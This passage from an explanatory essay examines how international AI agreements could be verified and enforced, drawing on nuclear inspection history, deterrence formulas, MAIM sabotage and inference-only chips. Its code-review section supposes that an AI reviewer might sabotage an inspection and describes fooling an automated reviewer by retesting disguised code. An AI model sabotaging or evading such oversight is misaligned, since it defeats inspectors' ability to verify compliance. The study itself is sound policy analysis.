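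The formula works only if the operator commits to the records before learning which segments the inspectors will choose. Otherwise the operator could correct just those. It also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. But chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because they add and round numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies. If that tolerance lets half of the false segments pass, 300 reruns have only a 78% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the segments. An operator might also design code or data to fool the rerun, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for that.

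The two sides must also agree on a computer for the rerun. A company won't want to load its code and model onto a rival government's machine, and the rival has no reason to trust the company's. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, but call this "a tall order".

Even a perfect rerun tests only what is in the records. If the operator left a job out, no sample will include it, so inspectors still have to account for the chip-hours. If the operator honestly declared a project that inspectors wrongly judged harmless, f is zero and every rerun will match the record, however many the inspectors do.

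### When the declared work is research

Such misjudgements are most likely with research. Suppose a team is looking for a way to train models with half the computation. A hospital could use the method to cut its electricity bill, and a leading developer could use it to train a more capable model on the same chips. Even the team may not know who will use the result.

Measurements of the chips won't reliably show whether a site is doing restricted research. A program that analyses power use and memory traffic might distinguish training from inference, which would be enough if an agreement banned all new training. But Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce this way.

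His preferred check on declared laboratories is automated code review. An AI system would screen all their code, along with experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. The inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed the code that actually ran. Misleading code might trick the reviewer, or the reviewer might try to sabotage the inspection. If staff could test their code against a copy of the reviewer, they could keep rewriting it until it passed. If the reviewer missed one disguised version in 50, they would need 50 attempts on average. Keeping the reviewer secret and recording every submission would make this harder.

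Scher suggests placing auditors in AI laboratories, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor could sit in on meetings and ask questions that a code reviewer might miss, such as why a team needed a particular experiment. But a good auditor would have to understand frontier research, which few people do, and would learn the laboratory's best ideas in the process. Requiring laboratories to keep records and hand them over on request would be less intrusive but would provide weaker evidence.

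Laboratories could also register research plans before starting work, as medical researchers do before experimenting on people. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also leave cheats with fewer excuses, because an unregistered experiment would itself be a breach. But reviewers would have to predict results, as American officials do with virus research. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer in 2017 would have had little reason to stop them.

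A rule against running unfamiliar methods on large clusters would require less foresight. Inspectors would compare the training code with methods already in use and question anything new that might matter to frontier AI. A covert team could still develop a method on a few hidden chips, but would have trouble using it on the largest declared clusters.

Another option is to replace judgements about purpose with limits on things inspectors can measure. Scher suggests, for example, that a rule could cap code at 5% of a model's training data, which might keep the model from becoming good at AI research. But a model within that limit could still train on more code than one that exceeds it, since 4% of 20 trillion words is more than 10% of 5 trillion. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that inspectors can prove a developer followed a technical rule without knowing whether the rule achieves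 its aim.

### Three inspections or seven

More access would reduce some of these doubts, but governments have often refused it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to a chronology in TIME. The following year the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies".

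A misunderstanding worsened the dispute over the number of inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in 1962, without an interpreter. The Soviets apparently understood that the United States would accept two to four inspections, and that December their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the supposed offer. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets would go no higher than three.

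Better science might not have produced the right number. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov rejected any scientific basis for it and said that each country's own instruments were sufficient. Daley (2026), writing in War on the Rocks, considers both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

A simple calculation supports Daley's view. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits could make detection close to certain. The Western governments also worried that an agreement without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent for later treaties, according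 to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because such a ban didn't require inspectors on Soviet soil. Testing continued underground and became routine there, as the National Security Archive notes.

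### What inspectors learn by accident

Khrushchev's complaint about spies was self-serving but not absurd. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of fear explains much of the history of arms control. In their account, a government can remove the danger of secret cheating, which people usually blame for failed negotiations, by letting inspectors see enough to detect it. But inspectors who see that much may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting.

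Inspection therefore has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 150 if inspectors caught it. It will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40%. If each visit has a 10% chance of exposing a violation, five visits a year are just enough. But if the government thinks a fifth visit would reveal enough to tempt the other side to attack, it will accept only four, which give a 34% chance of detection. No number of visits then satisfies both sides. A better instrument that raised the chance per visit to 15% would make four visits enough.

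In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals nothing of military value beyond whether a country is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. The basic version leaves out false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make an agreement harder to sustain, since a country that complied might be punished anyway.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The United States was trying to remove him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. If an AI laboratory refused to show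 its code, inspectors would likewise not know whether it was concealing a violation or protecting a trade secret.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

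A neutral inspectorate could also limit its reports to whether a country had complied, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, sometimes with intensive inspections.

### Hard to tell apart and used everywhere

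Some technologies make the conflict between detection and secrecy much worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

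| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed limits that they could check by satellite | Warships between the world wars: naval powers agreed limits that they could check by spying |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: most governments accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: governments agreed almost no limits |

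Nuclear inspections were tolerable partly because a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they mentioned no wider threat to the country's defences.

Satellites were much harder to control. The superpowers held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that could meet a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The Americans said they wouldn't use the Shuttle that way but couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

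Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the same position as satellites, and they foresee insurmountable problems for international controls. They suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, but they acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence is less discouraging for limits on large training runs than for limits on research. Only five of the 24 technologies belong in the table's bottom right corner, and the study deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Inspectors also wouldn't need to tell civilian training from military training if a limit applied equally to both. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1920s and 1930s, when governments could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles more easily than one on military vehicles alone, but would have had to give up cars and lorries.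 A ban on all advanced AI research would likewise be easier to check than a ban on dangerous research alone, but it would forbid far more useful work.

### When better checks reveal more

Daley argues that in AI, solving one inspection problem can make another worse. His test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. Inspectors could ask for more data to check that neither country had exceeded the declared amount, but those data might reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its chips or which data centres did intelligence work. Filtering the data would protect those secrets but leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access.

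AI would also make the data more revealing. Even brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory experimented. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, they might help a rival predict the laboratory's next model. The rival could also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley proposes "filterability" as a standard. Inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He doubts that anyone has shown this to be possible against a determined government.

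Daley identifies a real danger but doesn't measure how large it is. A better inspection method can also reveal less, as the missile sensor did. Several proposed AI checks would work similarly. Inspectors could run an agreed program inside a protected part of a chip and get the result without seeing the model or data. A device on the network could compare traffic with the declared work and report only discrepancies. Automated code review would keep most of the code from human inspectors.

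These methods would weaken Daley's argument considerably if they worked, but most are unproven against governments. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they examined needed years of research and that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. However, they thought engineers could design and test one secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. In 2026, Scher still listed chip monitoring among the measures that need significant development.

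Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that governments could evade the checks on chips and networks until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering need much less preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and watch the machines in person. That would help an agreement start sooner, but it would bring back the fear of spying that the technology is meant to reduce. Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their analysis doesn't cover small-scale research.

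## What happens after a violation is found

Fred Iklé (1961), in *After Detection—What?*, asked what anyone would do after detecting a secret nuclear test, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about how to detect one. Iklé was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He argued that a government thinking of cheating weighs the likely response as well as the chance of detection. Even near-certain detection won't stop a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*).

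Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and would probably fail without military measures behind them. Some military measures, such as resuming one's own tests, only restore the situation before the agreement. If a violator faces nothing worse, it gains by cheating undetected and loses nothing if caught. Iklé therefore wanted punishment that left the violator worse off than if it had never cheated, although this would cost the injured country money and risk an arms race.

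An AI agreement would have the same weakness if its only penalty was to release the other members from their limits. A country that had secretly trained a forbidden model would keep its head start while its rivals resumed training.

### When cheating pays

Let p be the chance that others detect a violation in time to act, and r the chance that their response then works. The violator gains B if it succeeds and loses L if the others stop it. It expects to lose by cheating if

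p·r·L > (1 − p·r)·B

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the others stop the violator 40% of the time, so L must exceed 1.5 times B.

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Chance that the response works (r) | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 × B |
| 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 × B |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 × B |

Perfect detection does little good if the response usually fails.

The prospect of a decisive advantage makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a government believes that superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals, and values that dominance at ten times the worst harm they could do to it. Then p·r, the chance that detection and response both work, must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If each worked 95% of the time, both would work only about 90% of the time, which is not enough.

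The formula also assumes that an effective response takes away the whole gain, but nobody can take back hidden copies of a model's weights. If the violator keeps a share k of the gain after punishment, the loss L must exceed B × ((1 − p·r)/(p·r) + k). In the example with a 40% chance of being stopped, L must exceed 2B if the violator keeps half the gain and 2.5B if it keeps all of it.

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) quantifies the harm that false accusations do. In its model, x is the chance that inspectors act against a country that cheats, and y is the chance that they leave a country that complies alone. The country values undetected cheating at 1 and a false accusation at 0, with detected cheating (D) and accepted compliance (C) in between. It complies if x(1 − D) + yC > 1.

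Suppose D is 0.2, C is 0.6 and x is 0.8. If inspectors leave complying countries alone 95% of the time, the left side is 1.21 and the country complies. If they leave them alone only half the time, it falls to 0.94 and the country cheats. Lippitz and Strait assume that inspectors always act once the evidence passes a set level, but Iklé argued that governments often don't.

### North Korea's fourteen years

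In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy soon after they began work. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992, when it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The IAEA analysed samples from the extraction plant and concluded that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

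The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. That October, the United States instead made a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decision.

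The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly trying to enrich uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from stored fuel. It tested a bomb in October 2006, about fourteen years after the IAEA found the discrepancy. Five days later, the Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme.

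North Korea did everything Iklé had warned about. It discouraged an attack with its artillery, used uranium to get around the plutonium freeze, and withstood sanctions while its people bore the hardship. The freeze still delayed its bomb by years.

Writing before the test, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. One reason was that a violation seldom threatens everybody: Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq. If a dangerous AI system threatened every country, more governments might have a reason to act. Roberts also feared that failure with both Iraq and North Korea could lead other countries to abandon the treaties. North Korea did get the bomb, but South Korea and Japan have not followed.

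### The reactor outside Baghdad

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, without waiting for proof of a violation. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and had not yet started operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Defenders of the strike argue that the reactor could have produced plutonium for a weapon, and that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made secret plutonium production difficult. They also argue that the attack made Saddam Hussein want a bomb more.

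The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the strike in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that it set off a secret weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later. If she is right, the strike slowed the work but strengthened Iraq's intention to build a bomb. Nobody can say which effect would have mattered more, because the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

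The strike also changed what inspectors had to look for. Osirak was a large building at a known location, but the programme that replaced it was spread over sites the IAEA didn't know about. An effective response to one project can therefore lower the chance of detecting the next.

### Iran after 2018

The United States restored sanctions after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018, so Iran faced much of the punishment for cheating while it was still complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in July 2019. In 2021 it reduced inspectors' access and started enriching uranium to 60%.

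Iran blames the American withdrawal for the dispute over inspections. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that Iran chose to stockpile far more highly enriched uranium than it could plausibly need for civilian purposes. Both explanations have some merit. The withdrawal removed much of the reward for compliance, but it didn't compel Iran to enrich to 60%.

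The IAEA regularly reported how much uranium Iran had, so detection was not the problem here either. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

The strikes did lasting damage. In October 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

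But inspectors lost track of the uranium. Before the attack they had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They still can't say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is or what state it is in. With further enrichment, that would be enough for up to ten weapons. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and that the attack prevented a visit inspectors had planned for the next day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Libnanews points out that none of this proves Iran has diverted anything.

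A second American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again. The heaviest fighting had subsided by April, but the two sides have not agreed on an end to the war. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. China and Russia, which both have a veto there, had objected. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that the UN sanctions committee was already paralysed.

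Iran has since hardened its position. It let inspectors visit its Bushehr power plant in September but has kept them out of the bombed sites. In mid-November, a deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. The foreign minister then called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

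Iran also argues that inspections during the war would help its enemies choose targets, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Khrushchev made a similar complaint about spies, but it is harder to persuade any government that inspection is safe once countries have bombed sites that inspectors visited.

### Years for diplomacy, months for software

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time between |
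|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | IAEA finds the plutonium discrepancy, 1992 | First nuclear test, October 2006 | About 14 years |
| Iran | Iran exceeds the agreed limits, July 2019 | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| Iran | IAEA board declares a breach, June 2025 | Board refers Iran to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months |

The IAEA's board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council, while DeepSeek took only four to follow OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by about three-quarters in 15 months. By the time governments had agreed on a penalty, developers who weren't party to the dispute could build the forbidden model themselves.

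The comparison is somewhat unfair to diplomats, who could take years over North Korea and Iran partly because building and running reactors and enrichment plants takes years. They might move faster if they knew they had only months. Governments can also act quickly when they don't need anyone's agreement, as Israel did when it attacked Iran one day after the board's decision.

### Deterrence by sabotage

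In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a response that needs no Security Council vote. They expect major powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects that could upset the balance of power, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

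The argument starts from a case where only one country has AI systems better than any human scientist. That country could develop weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do either, so they would try to stop its AI project first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think these controls could succeed. The biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government that knows this should hesitate before starting the most threatening projects.

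The threats would form an escalation ladder. A rival would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other government a chance to back down. The proposal also includes talks about what would provoke an attack and inspections that could eventually replace some of the spying.

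Unlike nuclear retaliation, the attack would come before the project succeeded. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison now looks less encouraging. The strikes wrecked plants but also ended the inspections that could have shown where the uranium went.

### Where the red line would go

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A rival must not be able to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is.

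Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops its successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, since some people think such systems could advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. A country could also approach the line gradually. If its AI systems did 60% of the research one month and 62% the next, no single increase would seem worth a war. General improvements in programming would also bring the country closer, even if nobody was aiming at automated research.

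Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks.

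The power grid is a weak comparison because millions of people would notice if it failed. A recursion would run on private computers, and outsiders might see only a data centre as busy as usual.

### Hidden targets and repeated delays

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on the risk that a government that can't see its rival's progress will strike too late or attack a harmless project. MIRI adds that the proposed solution, using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, is circular because without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

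Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one made before the damage. MIRI cites the computer worm Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. In the strategy exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

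If a project needs 12 months of work and sabotage destroys two months' progress in every three, the project will take about three years. But if efficiency triples each year, the same capability will by then need only 1/27 of the original compute, and a project that small is easier to hide. The delay is still valuable if governments use it to develop safeguards.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep model weights from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. These requirements may be incompatible.

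Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. That rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and refusing to negotiate would make its intentions clearer.

### Two nuclear powers

A threat may not deter a government that would lose as much by obeying it as by defying it. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues make this point in an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its programme whether it stops the work itself or another country sabotages it, so L in the deterrence formula is little more than the money and time wasted.

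Governments could raise L by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but such threats between nuclear powers could start a much larger war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage of this kind has mostly happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

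(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10% and I is negligible, the prize must be worth nine times the damage. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner becomes so dominant that nobody can retaliate. If the winner loses control of its system, everyone suffers, including countries that held back. Fear of disaster therefore gives each country less reason to hold back than fear of nuclear retaliation would.

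Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation, because it happens before anyone has won. They also argue that critics blame their proposal for dangers that come from the race itself, and that without agreed warnings and steps, frightened governments might strike earlier and harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them, since it finds a risk of escalation under both deterrence and an open race. It describes this risk as a substantial drawback of deterrence, but argues that deterrence could also allow more time for safety research. It says any such arrangement would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

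Much depends on whether leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that AI has the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They also question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could make a lead of months insurmountable. If they are right, rivals have a strong motive to carry out their threats, but the leader has an equally strong motive to take the risk. Otherwise, the leader would be easier to deter, but its rivals would have less reason to attack a nuclear power over a data centre.

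MIRI doesn't reject force in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in an agreement to halt frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI disagrees with Hendrycks and his colleagues mainly over where to draw the line, and would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

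## Agreements designed to work when the threshold is known

If governments controlled the production of AI chips, a developer could know exactly how much compute a dangerous model takes and still have no way to get it. Agreements that limit something physical are attractive for this reason. Other designs would also limit research, keep any covert programme small compared with legal ones, or leave enough time to catch a violator. Some researchers would instead assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and prepare for that.

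### Chips that can run a model but not train one

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that for perhaps ten years, governments would stop factories from making chips that can train such models, and the factories would make inference-only chips instead. Three of the researchers add in Mint that governments would phase out the old training-capable chips as the replacements arrived.

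A model's weights stay the same while it answers a question. During training, the chips also have to work out how each weight contributed to an error, change the weights and share the changes with one another. An inference-only chip would make some of these operations impractical. Holliday says designers could also restrict the chips to models that had passed safety standards. Inspectors could then check a chip's design instead of judging each computation, which would greatly reduce the problem that permitted and forbidden work look alike.

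Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has already built a chip of this kind, called the HC1. It permanently etched into the chip the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 such chips.

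The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. Someone could train an adapter on an ordinary chip and load it onto a hardwired one, so a rule about approved models would have to cover adapters too.

Few companies have wanted chips that run a single model, because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Mint points out that a pause would remove that drawback. More flexible inference chips would be easier to sell but harder to trust. Scher and Thiergart note that engineers could probably use some existing ones, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. They rate credible inference-only chips as moderately feasible and expect them to take one to four years.

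The industry is also building inference systems that include chips capable of training models. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia and AMD now split inference into two stages. General-purpose processors handle the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation at once, and specialised chips generate the answer. A data centre built this way would still contain plenty of hardware that can train a model, so a hardwired pause would also need a new kind of chip for processing prompts.

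A hardwired pause would also leave most inference alone. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that training limits matter less if developers have already trained dangerous systems, because an authority then has to control how people run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary may become unreliable as developers get more out of inference and fine-tuning. Approved models could also help researchers invent better training methods during the pause. Nobody could try those methods at scale, but they would be ready to use if the pause ended or failed.

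### The machines only one company makes

The plan relies on a supply chain with several near-monopolies. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Their mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss, and shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. High-purity quartz comes from a handful of places, and only a few countries supply refined rare earths. The three main makers of fast memory are SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

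Fithian says China has come closest to having the whole chip supply chain in one country, but it can build only the second-best type of chip-printing machine and still needs foreign components. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips. He thinks they could greatly slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but doesn't claim they could stop it.

Barnett considers what might end this advantage, including the speculative possibility of making AI chips without enormous factories. Kemp's history of the centrifuge is a warning, because ordinary industry eventually became able to make centrifuges. A ban on training-capable chips would also give excluded countries a strong reason to build their own supply chains.

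Chips that companies have already sold are a more immediate problem. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips, so about 300,000 would still be missing. Governments would have to find 99.5% to leave only about 100,000. The missing chips would probably have many different owners, which makes them less dangerous than one large cluster. Fithian adds that a business spending $10 million on computers will report it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction, although a secret state project would not.

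Mint suggests the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips five months today. In ten years, the same five-month run would need about 7,300 chips if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, 500 if it improves by 1.7, and fewer than two if it improves by 3. This simple calculation overstates what small clusters can do, and a shortage of large training runs might slow research. Even so, a ten-year pause looks plausible only if efficiency improves far more slowly than it has recently. Mint would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would reduce the harm to science but might also produce more efficient training methods.

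A pause would have a large financial cost. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors made those commitments expecting rapid progress. The Mint article concedes that a pause could also turn the owners of the approved models into privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

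### Sixteen chips and a research ban

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes controls on both hardware and research. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Developers could continue to run these models but couldn't legally train new ones with that much compute.

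Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. MIRI hopes tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would later reduce the number of visits.

The cluster limit makes the training limit harder to evade. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas a hidden cluster of 1,000 could do it in four weeks. A developer who knew both limits would still need to hide far more hardware than the agreement allows.

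However, a developer who stayed within the training limit could build better models as methods improved. If a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, as in the earlier invented example, a run of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times too small. It would become large enough in less than six years if efficiency tripled every year, or in almost 24 years if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year. MIRI would therefore also ban restricted research. It says the ban should be narrow, but might later extend to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

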